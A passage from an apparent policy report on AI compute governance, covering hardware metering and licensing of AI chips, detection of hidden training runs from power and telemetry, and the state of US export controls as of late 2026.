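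A lot of computation could still be hidden in a large data center. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the hidden work could reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 20 days.

The bound falls to zero when declared work keeps a chip busy all the time, so inspectors should pay most attention to chips with a lot of unused capacity. They can't subtract a fixed idle power for these chips because idle power varies. An idle A100 drew 62.9 W when cold and 96.2 W just after heavy use. Typical readings for the different idle states span a narrower range of 23.9 W, but across 100,000 chips that comes to 21 GWh a year, more than 40% of the energy for the example run of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

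Electricity readings are much better for catching a chip that reports no work at all than for settling a dispute about a few percent. An idle chip doesn't draw a steady 700 W, so a meter could expose a secret run on chips that were supposedly switched off.

### Recognizing training from its power pattern

A classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories, can tell whether a chip is training a model or answering users from how its power use changes from moment to moment. Total power use doesn't contain this information. During training, a chip repeats a cycle of predicting, working out corrections and updating the model's weights, and chips that train together also pause to exchange results. A chip that answers users does none of the correcting or updating.

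The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues. Ansari explains that classifiers reached that accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. Three projects in 2026, each using a different signal, went further and tested deliberate disguises.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses nine GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second through Nvidia's management software. The data come from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training and then retrained a classifier meant to detect it. The disguises included slowing the clock, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with ordinary use. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it only on the other kinds.

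For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million samples a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, plus 680 recordings of disguised training. The best clue to training was the drop in power while the chip updated the model's weights.

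*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated data to study how a power meter for a whole site could detect AI training. When many chips train in step, their combined power rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the detector follows a gradually changing frequency instead of looking for a fixed one. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

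| Signal | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster data | 95% accuracy | Not tested |
| Readings from the GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 95.2% average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises, but 43–87% when the evader knew an earlier classifier's internals |
| Probe on one GPU's cables | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three unfamiliar disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Site meter (simulated) | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods |

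(Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as the GPU-reading classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar disguises, but that is its score on the whole collection.)

Both real-hardware classifiers had the most trouble with the same disguise, in which the owner trains only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and scatters the updates among long stretches of ordinary use. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an update, which raised detection to at least 98%. They designed the rule after seeing this disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new one. LoRA also limits what a model can learn, which makes it a poor way to hide the training of a large new model from scratch.

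Disguising a training run takes extra computing power. In the four models where Gargiulo and Kulp measured this, their disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model. The best way to evade the simulated site meter was to vary the amount of work between updates drastically. In small training experiments, this took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for large runs, a developer would need about two to four times as many licenses. The evasion also works poorly over longer periods. With a full day of data, the detector found at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of innocent cases.

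False alarms add up when inspectors watch many chips. The GPU-reading classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of its samples of other work. At that rate, checking 100,000 chips doing other work once would produce about 3,000 false alarms, so an inspector would need stronger evidence or repeated alarms. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. There is now a rate for the simulated site meter, but it depends on how the researchers modeled ordinary use, and they caution that other equipment with a regular cycle could set off the detector.

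The probe's accuracy may also be lower in practice. Its recordings of ordinary use covered prompt processing but not answer generation, and the largest model had 21 billion parameters. Nobody has yet tested the site detector on a real data center. A large enough battery could smooth out the rhythm entirely, although the owner would still need a source for the energy.

Readings taken inside the GPU also pass through software controlled by the owner, who could replay readings recorded during permitted work while the chip trained a model. The classifier therefore needs much the same protections as a license meter. One of its developers is raising money on Manifund, a funding site, for a test rig with current probes, magnetic sensors, microphones and a thermal camera. The project page gives no results.

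### Timing and memory tests

An inspector can also learn how busy a GPU is by giving it extra work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tested whether this works without trusting the chip's firmware or the computer it is attached to. The inspector sends a puzzle with fresh random numbers, checks the answer, and times the response, which takes longer if the GPU is busy.

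They built four tests that strain different parts of the chip:

- **Hash search.** The GPU tries many inputs until one produces a hash below a set limit. The work is easy to divide among its cores, but luck makes the timing vary.
- **Sequential squaring.** Each step needs the previous result, so extra cores can't shorten a chain. The times are more predictable.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies large matrices on its tensor cores, and the inspector checks the result with a much quicker calculation.
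- **Memory residency.** The inspector fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a calculation that reads it.

Running language models alongside the puzzles slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. Monfared and colleagues ran the hash and squaring tests on an older T4 GPU and the other two on an H100.

The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of test data on the H100, an answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the host computer's memory. Qwen2.5-72B was too big for the remaining space, so it pushed some of the data out and delayed the answer. A 350-millisecond gap is large enough to detect despite ordinary internet delays, unlike the 2.3-millisecond margin in SAGE, the earlier timing test for unmodified GPU code.

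The memory test hardly slows other work, but it takes up most of the memory. On an 80-gigabyte chip, 60 gigabytes of test data would leave room for a model with about 10 billion 16-bit parameters and nothing else. Few customers would accept that. The other tests need less memory but have to run continuously, which uses power and slows legitimate work.

Monfared and colleagues don't set alarm thresholds or report how often the tests would be wrong. They checked that the memory test worked remotely and when the GPU had already read the data before the challenge, but they don't claim full resistance to a determined adversary. As with SAGE, an owner could use a spare GPU to answer challenges meant for a busy one, because the researchers' method of identifying hardware from tiny rounding differences can identify the GPU model but not the individual chip.

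The tests also don't count operations. Alongside a meter, they would be most useful for checking chips reported as idle, since a late answer from one would give the inspector a reason to investigate.

### Heat, satellites and network traffic

An inspector can compare counts with energy use only at known sites. To look for others, the inspector can search for heat, because almost all the electricity a chip draws becomes heat. At 700 W each, 100,000 chips would give off about 70 megawatts. Ansari reports that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. Satellite photographs can also show construction, cooling equipment and new power lines, which the inspector could compare with the chip inventory.

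Small sites are much harder to find this way. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. If a developer divided the 70 megawatts among 1,000 sites, each would give off less than half as much heat as BLOOM's training did. Heat also doesn't show whether computers are training AI or doing other work, since a climate simulation can use as much power.

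Encryption hides the contents of network traffic but usually not its size and timing, so regular exchanges among several data centers might suggest that they are training a model together. Low-communication training makes this evidence much weaker, because exchanges as small as those in the *Covenant-72B* run could easily go unnoticed among a large company's other traffic. Traffic inside a data center is heavier and more regular, but the inspector would need access to the network equipment to observe it.

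An inspector cannot tell from these signals which model the chips are training. Two developers could train the same type of network on similar chips and produce almost the same power pattern, even if one used medical records and the other used computer code. The pattern also would not show whether this week's run started from last week's weights, which the inspector needs to know to add up the compute for one model.

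Very detailed measurements can reveal something about a model's design. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers recovered the structure of neural networks, and sometimes their weights, from physical signals. An owner might therefore accept a slow electricity meter but object to a fast probe beside each chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting the owner inspect a random sample of the measuring devices for unauthorized functions.

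## What the chip does when its license runs out

Counting a chip's work limits its owner only if the chip does less once its allowance reaches zero. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip stops working until it has a new license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows either an automatic shutdown or a severe slowdown. A harsher response leaves a thief with less usable computing power, but it also disrupts an honest owner's work more when a renewal fails.

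### Stopping, slowing down or losing the network

If the chip halts immediately, a thief can't keep using it, but an honest owner loses any unsaved work. If a job on 10,000 chips saves its progress once an hour, an unexpected stop wastes 5,000 chip-hours on average. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) also objects that a full shutdown stops work unrelated to AI.

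The chip could switch off its arithmetic units but still let the owner copy data out of its memory, so that unsaved work isn't lost. This would not help a thief who wants to compute. An honest owner would rarely need it, since software could read the remaining allowance and save the work before it runs out.

Owners of chips with security blocks have another reason to stop early. If only a few blocks run out, the chip might give wrong answers instead of none, because Petrie expects a chip with broken parts to make errors. Ordinary firmware could prevent this by pausing the chip before any block reaches zero.

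If each throttled chip keeps a fraction $p$ of its performance, $N$ of them can do the work of $pN$ licensed chips. At 1%, 100,000 throttled chips equal 1,000 licensed ones, which would take 9.5 months to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP if each ran at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and 40% utilization. A million throttled chips would take 29 days. They would be expensive to run, because a chip draws power even when it does almost nothing. At 80 watts each, 100,000 throttled chips would use 8 megawatts, while 1,000 licensed chips at 700 watts each would use 0.7 megawatts.

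Ma and colleagues show how hard it may be to get down to 1%. They simulated an A100 running parts of language models and restricted its memory system. They aimed to restrain a dangerous AI system, but the same controls could enforce a license. Making the chip's shared cache respond eight times more slowly cut performance by 80% while a model generated an answer, but had almost no effect while it processed a prompt. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size instead mainly slowed prompt processing.

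A thief would choose whatever work the throttle affected least. Ma and colleagues didn't test training, which probably resembles prompt processing because both multiply large matrices. Even a throttle that cut every kind of work by 80% would leave 100,000 chips with the computing power of 20,000, enough to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in two weeks. The restrictions took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, so they could work well as a warning stage. The chip could slow all kinds of work to close to 1% of normal speed by pausing for 99 milliseconds in every 100.

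Another option is to disable only the fast links between chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists restricted bandwidth among the ways to prevent unauthorized training. An honest owner could still run any model that fits on one chip at full speed, but so could a thief. 100,000 unlicensed chips could run 100,000 separate small jobs as well as licensed chips could. Low-communication training would also let the unlicensed chips work together to some extent.

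A grace period delays any of these responses, so an honest owner loses nothing if a new license arrives before the period ends. It also gives a thief the same extra time, and 100,000 chips running at full speed for three days can perform about $10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Response | What an honest owner loses | What 100,000 unlicensed chips can do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | All use of the chip and any unsaved work | Nothing |
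| Halt, with copying allowed | All use of the chip | Nothing |
| Throttling to 1% | Almost all speed | The work of 1,000 chips |
| Fast links disabled | Large jobs | The work of 100,000 chips on small jobs |
| Three-day grace period | Nothing, if a license arrives in time | Three days of normal work |

### What unlicensed products do today

Nvidia already sells software that degrades in steps. Its virtual GPU (vGPU) software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers, share one GPU. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts at full capability and loses performance over time if it can't get a license from a server. Citrix, which sells virtual desktop software, reproduces the steps:

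| Time without a license | Graphics | CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stops working |

Full capability returns when the machine gets a license, though the user may have to restart some programs. A license lasts one day by default, and an administrator can set any period from ten minutes to seven days. The machine doesn't need a connection to the server while its license is valid.

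This arrangement suits a company that wants to collect fees without interrupting paying customers. It would not suit export control because, according to the guide, the time is measured from when the virtual machine started and loaded the driver. If so, restarting the machine would give it another 20 minutes at full speed. A thief who needed two minutes to save his work and restart would keep about 90% of the machine's performance indefinitely.

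A chip with a grace period would have to record in secure memory how much of that period the owner had used. Petrie's security blocks start with no allowance and don't need to retain any data, so they couldn't safely allow a grace period at startup. The authorizer would have to include the extra time in each license.

Intel On Demand was closer to a license in hardware. Intel offered it either as a one-time license that activated extra features of a processor or as a metered version that charged customers for using them. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, the processor itself checked the license and updated its settings, and the owner then had to switch the machine off and on again to activate the feature fully. The processor could also supply a "meter certificate" showing how much the owner had used the licensed features.

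Without a license, a customer's Intel processor still worked and lacked only the extra features. A one-time license never needed renewal, so an activated feature didn't depend on Intel's servers staying up. An AI chip that stops when its allowance runs out can't be used at all until the license is renewed.

Intel made no formal announcement but appears to have abandoned the program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the program's public code repository in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the feature was in the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon server processors but is missing from Xeon 6. TechRadar attributes the failure to customers who refused to pay for circuits already in their processors. If that's right, the problem was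 commercial, and buyers of AI chips may likewise object to hardware that needs permission to run.

### How renewals can stop a training run

In ordinary large-scale training, the chips wait for one another's results, so one stopped chip can hold up all the rest. Suppose 10,000 chips renew their licenses together, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to get one. The chance that at least one stops is

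$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-5}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

A ten-week run with 5.8-day licenses has about 12 renewals and a 70% chance of stopping at least once. With 100,000 chips, the chance of a stop is 63% at each renewal. These figures use an assumed failure rate, since no AI chip yet renews such licenses.

Other failures interrupt large runs far more often than failed renewals would. At the rate Meta experienced while training Llama 3.1, a run on 10,000 chips would have about 27 unexpected interruptions between one renewal and the next, or several a day. One failed renewal every two months would therefore hardly matter to the operator.

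Renewals would have to be much more reliable if each security block's request could fail separately. Ten thousand chips with 10,000 blocks each have 100 million blocks, so a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave about 1,000 blocks without a license at each renewal. To keep the chance of a stop near 10%, each block's failure rate would have to be about one in a billion.

The greater danger is a failure that affects many chips at once. If the license server is down when 10,000 licenses expire together, every chip stops, and the operator has no working chips to replace them with.

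**Early renewal.** A chip that requests its next license a day early can keep trying until the old one expires. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, allowing a second attempt reduces the chance that at least one of 10,000 chips gets no license from 9.5% to one in a million. Attempts during the same outage aren't independent, so the main risk is an outage that lasts longer than the time left on the license.

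**Spare licenses.** Petrie suggests storing several licenses on the chip to avoid interruptions. If each lasts for a time $L$ and the owner keeps $k$ spares, replacing each one when the chip starts to use it, then

$$\text{outage survived} = kL, \qquad \text{longest use after a refusal} = (k+1)L.$$

| License length | Spares | Outage survived | Longest use after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 0 | None | 6 days |
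| 6 days | 1 | 6 days | 12 days |
| 2 days | 3 | 6 days | 8 days |
| 1 day | 6 | 6 days | 7 days |

Several small licenses are better than one large spare because they protect an honest owner equally well and let the authorizer stop a chip sooner. However, a chip that records each license with a fuse would use 100 fuses in 100 days if each license lasted one day.

Staggering license expiry dates prevents one outage from stopping every chip. If 10,000 chips have 5.8-day licenses that all expire together, with no spares, a six-hour outage has about a 4% chance of stopping all of them. If the licenses expire evenly over the 5.8 days instead, every such outage stops about 430 chips.

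Staggering is better for a cloud company with thousands of unrelated customers. It is worse for a single synchronized run unless the operator has hundreds of spare chips, because losing 430 chips stops the run almost as surely as losing all of them. Staggering helps in both cases if the chips renew early, because the first failed renewals would warn the operator while every chip still had some allowance left.

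### Why a license might not arrive

A license can fail to arrive for quite different reasons, and the chip can't tell them apart:

| Cause | Who is affected | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The owners whom the authorizer refuses | Notice and an appeal before the last license expires |
| Network failure | A site or region | Spare licenses, or delivery on a storage device |
| Lost signing keys | Every chip that relies on them | Backups and several signers |
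| The authorizer closes | Everyone | A successor, or final licenses in safekeeping |
| War or sanctions | The owners in one country | Signers outside the dispute |

An authorizer could sign its refusals so that an honest owner could tell a refusal from a broken connection. But the chip couldn't treat the lack of a message as harmless, because a refused owner would withhold the refusal from the chip.

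An authorizer could also disappear within a chip's working life of about three years. The US reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, for example, lasted about fifteen months. A government that set up a licensing agency could guard against this by preparing a final, unlimited license for every chip, to release if the agency closed. Those licenses would be as valuable to a thief as the signing key, so several parties should have to agree before anyone could use them.

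Refusals could also affect people who had done nothing wrong. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay licenses broadly if they discovered very dangerous capabilities in a frontier system. Waiting a week might be reasonable for a training run but not for a hospital that relies on AI to read scans.

### Hospitals and other critical uses

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post against such controls, lists CT and MRI scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that contain its GPUs. Most of these machines wouldn't need licenses under a rule limited to data-center AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of 2023, data-center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced. A hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service is a harder case, because the service may use the chips that the rule covers.

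One solution is an emergency allowance that the owner can use without asking anyone. The chip would log each use and include it in its next usage report. An allowance of three days a year would provide 0.8% of the chip's full yearly compute, slightly less than a permanent throttle to 1% of full speed. But an owner of 100,000 chips could run them all for three days in a row and reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, which would take 9.5 months under the throttle.

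If the chip allows emergency use after its license runs out, it could disable its fast links to other servers during that time. A hospital could still run a model that fits on one server at full speed, but a large training run would become much harder. The chip would also have to record in secure memory how much emergency time it has used. Otherwise, a thief could reset the time by switching the chip off and on.

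Petrie's designs stop a chip unless it receives permission to run. A chip could instead keep working unless it receives an order to stop. An outage would then do no harm to honest owners, but the order couldn't reach a smuggled chip whose owner keeps it offline.

The default could depend on where the chip is. "On" may be good enough in a data center that inspectors visit, because they can make sure that a stop order arrives. Only "off" would work in places with a high risk of smuggling. But smugglers could divert chips set to "on", so the manufacturer would have to ship every chip with "off" as the default. The authorizer could then give inspected sites very long licenses, which would have nearly the same effect as an "on" default.

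### Who can switch the chips off

In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China accused Nvidia of building kill switches and tracking into the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned the company's executives. Nvidia denied in a blog post that its chips contained any such controls. It also told American policymakers, some of whom wanted such controls, that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

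Nvidia's main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could obtain spare keys to decrypt its users' messages. Researchers found flaws that would let people tamper with the system, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of a back door reduced users' trust. The comparison is only partly fair, because a licensing key can't decrypt anything, but licensing circuits could also have flaws. Petrie accepts this, and one of his security goals is to prevent anyone from using the circuits to stop legitimate work, steal data or alter results.

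Nvidia also objects to controls that disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. A published licensing scheme wouldn't be secret, and an offline license doesn't involve a remote command, but Nvidia's complaint about ownership would still apply. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Under licensing, the car would stop every week unless the dealer approved another week's driving, so the owner would depend on the dealer even more.

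Nvidia's vGPU software also disables functions when a license is missing. The company could reply that customers choose to buy that software, and that it objects to permanent controls in the hardware. This difference matters because a buyer who dislikes the vGPU terms can use the GPU without the software.

Its warning about a single point of failure seems the strongest of these objections. An attacker could stop every chip in the system without breaking into any of them, by keeping the authorizer from signing new licenses until the spare ones ran out. Having several signers and large reserves of licenses makes such an attack harder, but larger reserves also let chips run longer after the authorizer legitimately refuses to renew their licenses.

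Foreign buyers also worry that the authorizer will refuse a license for political reasons. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let the US government find chips in export-controlled countries and deactivate them. Chinese regulators suspected the H20 of having much the same capability. O'Gara and colleagues argue that this capability could also benefit buyers in other countries, because the United States would have less reason to extend its export bans to them. Those buyers might accept a licensed chip if the alternative were no chip, but they would have to trust future American governments not to find new reasons to refuse a license. Ansari counts such concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to compute governance.

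A draft of the US Chip Security Act would prohibit features that disable a chip's functions without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Shared control is the usual way to prevent abuse by one government, but it protects only countries that hold enough of the keys. If the United States and four close allies held all five keys, China would be no safer than if the United States held the only one. Two rivals have to choose between controlling each other's chips and running their own independently. Each can stop the other's chips if a license needs both signatures, but neither can if one signature is enough.

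The rival governments could let either one sign alone for limited use, with the fast links disabled, but require both signatures for full use. A country's hospitals could then keep running their models during a dispute, but each side could still refuse to license the other's largest training runs.

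## Bringing metering to real chips: time, cost and law

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. That corresponds to levels 2 and 3 of the nine technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. By comparison, cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chip-hours each customer used, are at levels 7 to 9, and identity checks on large cloud customers are at levels 4 to 6.

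CNAS was more optimistic in January 2024, when it wrote that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of the necessary features. The two judgments are compatible because CNAS was describing individual features, while Ansari was describing a complete system. A chip can have secure boot and a device key without keeping a count that its owner can't alter.

Ansari also gives metering a single rating, although the difficulty varies greatly between firmware, security blocks and a guarantee processor. He gives some other mechanisms two ratings because their versions differ. By his definitions, firmware that counts cycles might qualify as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research, at least on a chip with suitable protected memory. A guarantee processor in an enclosure that can resist tampering by a state's laboratory would not qualify.

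### How long development would take

The time estimates come mainly from CNAS and from Petrie's firmware paper, both published in 2024. They make sense only if counted from when a manufacturer commits engineers to the work, so the table shows when each stage would end if that happened in January 2027.

| Stage | Estimate | If work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware proof of concept (Petrie) | 3 months | April 2027 |
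| More robust firmware (Petrie) | 6 months | July 2027 |
| Firmware on new and existing chips (Petrie's best case) | 12 months | January 2028 |
| Chips with hardened security (CNAS) | 18 months to 4 years | July 2028 to January 2031 |
| Wide use of those chips (Ansari, citing the CNAS authors) | 4 more years | July 2032 to January 2035 |

Petrie also gives two to four years for a hardware version, but he cites CNAS for it, so it isn't an independent estimate. His firmware figures are his own rough guesses. He assumes that the chip already has the necessary security features, and he cautions that an accurate estimate would need details that manufacturers don't publish. CNAS assumes a serious effort by leading chip companies and expects protection against tampering to be the hardest part.

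The most optimistic of these dates have passed. Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware licensing could be in use within twelve months, and CNAS's shortest period, counted from publication, ended in July 2025. Ansari still found no working prototype in April 2026. The estimates of how long the work takes could still be right, because manufacturers may never have started it.

Petrie's firmware plan has lost some of its value because he based it on public documents about the H100. Nvidia is now selling its Vera Rubin chips, which are two generations newer, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. An H100 update in 2027 would cover an aging part of the stock, and someone would have to check separately whether the newer chips have enough protected memory.

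A few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so their governments could require meters in nearly all such chips. Ansari warns that this concentration is weakening and may last only about as long as it would take to develop metering and deploy it widely.

### The chips already sold

Building meters into new chips leaves the old ones as they are. If the world's installed computing power doubles every $d$ months, and every chip sold after a certain date has a meter, the unmetered share $t$ months later is

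$$2^{-t/d}.$$

Assuming a doubling time of ten months, the share after four years is $2^{-4.8}$, or about 3.6%. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Unmetered after 2 years | Unmetered after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9% | 0.9% |
| 10 months | 19% | 3.6% |
| 18 months | 40% | 16% |
| 24 months | 50% | 25% |

The unmetered share falls only because the total grows. If none of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for late 2025 ever got a meter, they could still carry out about 370 ten-week training runs at once, each of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

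The unmetered stock also doubles every ten months until the first metered chip goes on sale. If development took four years from late 2025, the stock would grow 28-fold, to about 440 million H100-equivalents. Growth may well slow before then, in which case the unmetered stock would be smaller but would remain a larger share of the total for longer.

At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 98% of today's chips would still work after four years. Owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more computation for the same electricity. A buyer who couldn't get a license might pay extra for an old chip that doesn't need one.

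A gap in the requirement could soon matter more than the old stock. Suppose one new chip in ten has no meter, because its manufacturer is in a country that doesn't require one. After four years, the unmetered share would be

$$0.036 + 0.1 \times 0.964 \approx 13\%,$$

and the amount of unmetered computing power would keep growing.

Firmware updates could reduce the number of older chips without metering if owners installed them. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update or make it a condition of the "presumption of approval" that eases an owner's future chip purchases. Manufacturers could also make it a condition of the warranty. These measures would probably persuade a cloud company that wants more chips, but they wouldn't persuade the owner of a smuggled chip, who has no approval or warranty to lose.

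### What American rules cover

The main American measures of 2026 concern where chips are, who uses them and how much capacity they provide. None of the measures below requires a chip to count its work.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the annual defense bill, not yet law | Location or inventory of exported AI chips |
| Draft global export rule | Withdrawn in March | Size of installations, and links between chips |
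| Interim rule on remote access | In force since November 19 | Capacity available to certain foreign companies |
| Nvidia's own policy | Announced November 30 | Identity and location of chips at foreign cloud companies |

The original bill, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. According to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a rewritten version advanced toward the full House on a 42 to 0 vote in March 2026. The latest version seems looser. As Eastland describes it, the department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the measure to the defense bill, which Congress still had to pass.

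A draft rule from early 2026 came closer to regulating how chips work together. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips might have needed an export license, according to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have had to monitor the chips, and the buyer to use software that prevented them from joining a larger cluster. This resembles the connection limits that O'Gara and colleagues describe, but in software. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, and installations of up to 200,000 might have required visits by American officials. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

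**The remote-access rule.** In November, the department tried to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they couldn't buy. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule requires an export license for chips going to any data center that will give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit width of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about $989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$ units, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s.

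This limit on capacity also limits the work that can be done in any fixed period. In a year, 750 such chips would fall just short of the EU's threshold. But the limit applies to a single data center or a linked group. A company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unlinked data centers and use 14,000 chips without exceeding the limit at any of them. Meters alone wouldn't reveal this, but customer records shared between providers would.

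The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that Nvidia will require specialized GPU cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence system. The system lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Even if each GPU equaled three H100s, they would make up less than 2% of the stock that Epoch AI estimated for late 2025. Nvidia will also continue to inspect sites after delivery.

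Eastland recalls that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement three days before its chief executive testified to senators about export controls. Political pressure can change what a company is willing to attempt, so a manufacturer's statement that metering is infeasible would deserve some skepticism.

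### What location tools share with metering

Fleet Intelligence combines readings from the hardware with firmware attestation, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's new GPU Fleet Intelligence platform*. A metering system would need some of the same parts:

| Part | Location check | Usage report | Offline license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key and registry | Needed | Needed | Needed if the chip requests licenses |
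| Firmware the owner can't replace | Needed | Needed | Needed if firmware checks licenses |
| Connection to outside servers | Needed | Optional | Not needed |
| Count the owner can't alter | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Secure memory that survives power cuts | Not needed for the count | Needed | Needed for numbered licenses |
| Throttle | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Nvidia's data-center chips already have device keys and verified firmware. Most of the remaining engineering work is on the protected count, the secure memory and the throttle, so a location requirement probably wouldn't shorten development much. It would help more with administration, by giving a regulator a list of exported chips, regular contact with their owners and experience in telling a smuggled chip from a broken one.

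Location checks also don't disable a chip that stops responding. If a smuggler took a tracked chip offline, the regulator would learn that it was missing, but the smuggler could keep using it. An offline license would prevent that use.

### The case for and against a mandate

The main commercial argument for metering is access to export markets. CNAS recommends "advance export market commitments", in which the government promises a chip company easier exports if it builds in specified security features. The idea comes from vaccine policy, where governments have promised to buy a vaccine if somebody develops it. For chips, the government might promise not to extend its controls to more countries, or to treat license applications for exports to lower-risk Chinese customers more favorably. The export sales would pay for development without public money.

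If officials trusted a chip to stop working after diversion, they would have less reason to hold up its sale. The November rule also requires export licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. Nvidia then suspended some orders in the four Asian countries, according to the Financial Times report summarized in Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). One source called the suspension a stopgap until the government explained how companies could get licenses.

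Metering wouldn't address the rule's other concern, remote access, because a count of operations doesn't identify the customer. Chip sellers have responded to that concern by going further than the rule. Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that they told cloud companies to exclude Chinese customers entirely if they wanted more chips.

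A ban on sales would also weaken the incentive to build meters. The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress may pass in the same defense bill, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban as permanent. If no security feature can make a sale legal, a manufacturer can't gain access to that market by adding one.

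The cost of the meter itself may matter less than how buyers react to it. If a manufacturer earns a profit of $m$ on each chip and metering costs $c$ per chip, its sales have to rise by

$$\frac{c}{m-c}$$

for it to break even. Take a chip that sells for \$30,000 at an assumed profit of \$21,000, with a meter that costs \$300. Sales would have to rise by about 1.4%. A company that gained 5% in new markets but lost 4% among its existing customers would end up slightly worse off.

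Existing customers might leave because they distrust the added circuits or firmware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that required security mechanisms would give attackers new ways in, and that location checks would be unreliable at scale. It also notes that the Clipper chip appeared in only one commercial phone. New vulnerabilities are a greater concern for licenses than for usage reports, because a flaw in a throttle could let an attacker shut down a data center. A reporting flaw would more often produce a wrong number, though it might also expose data.

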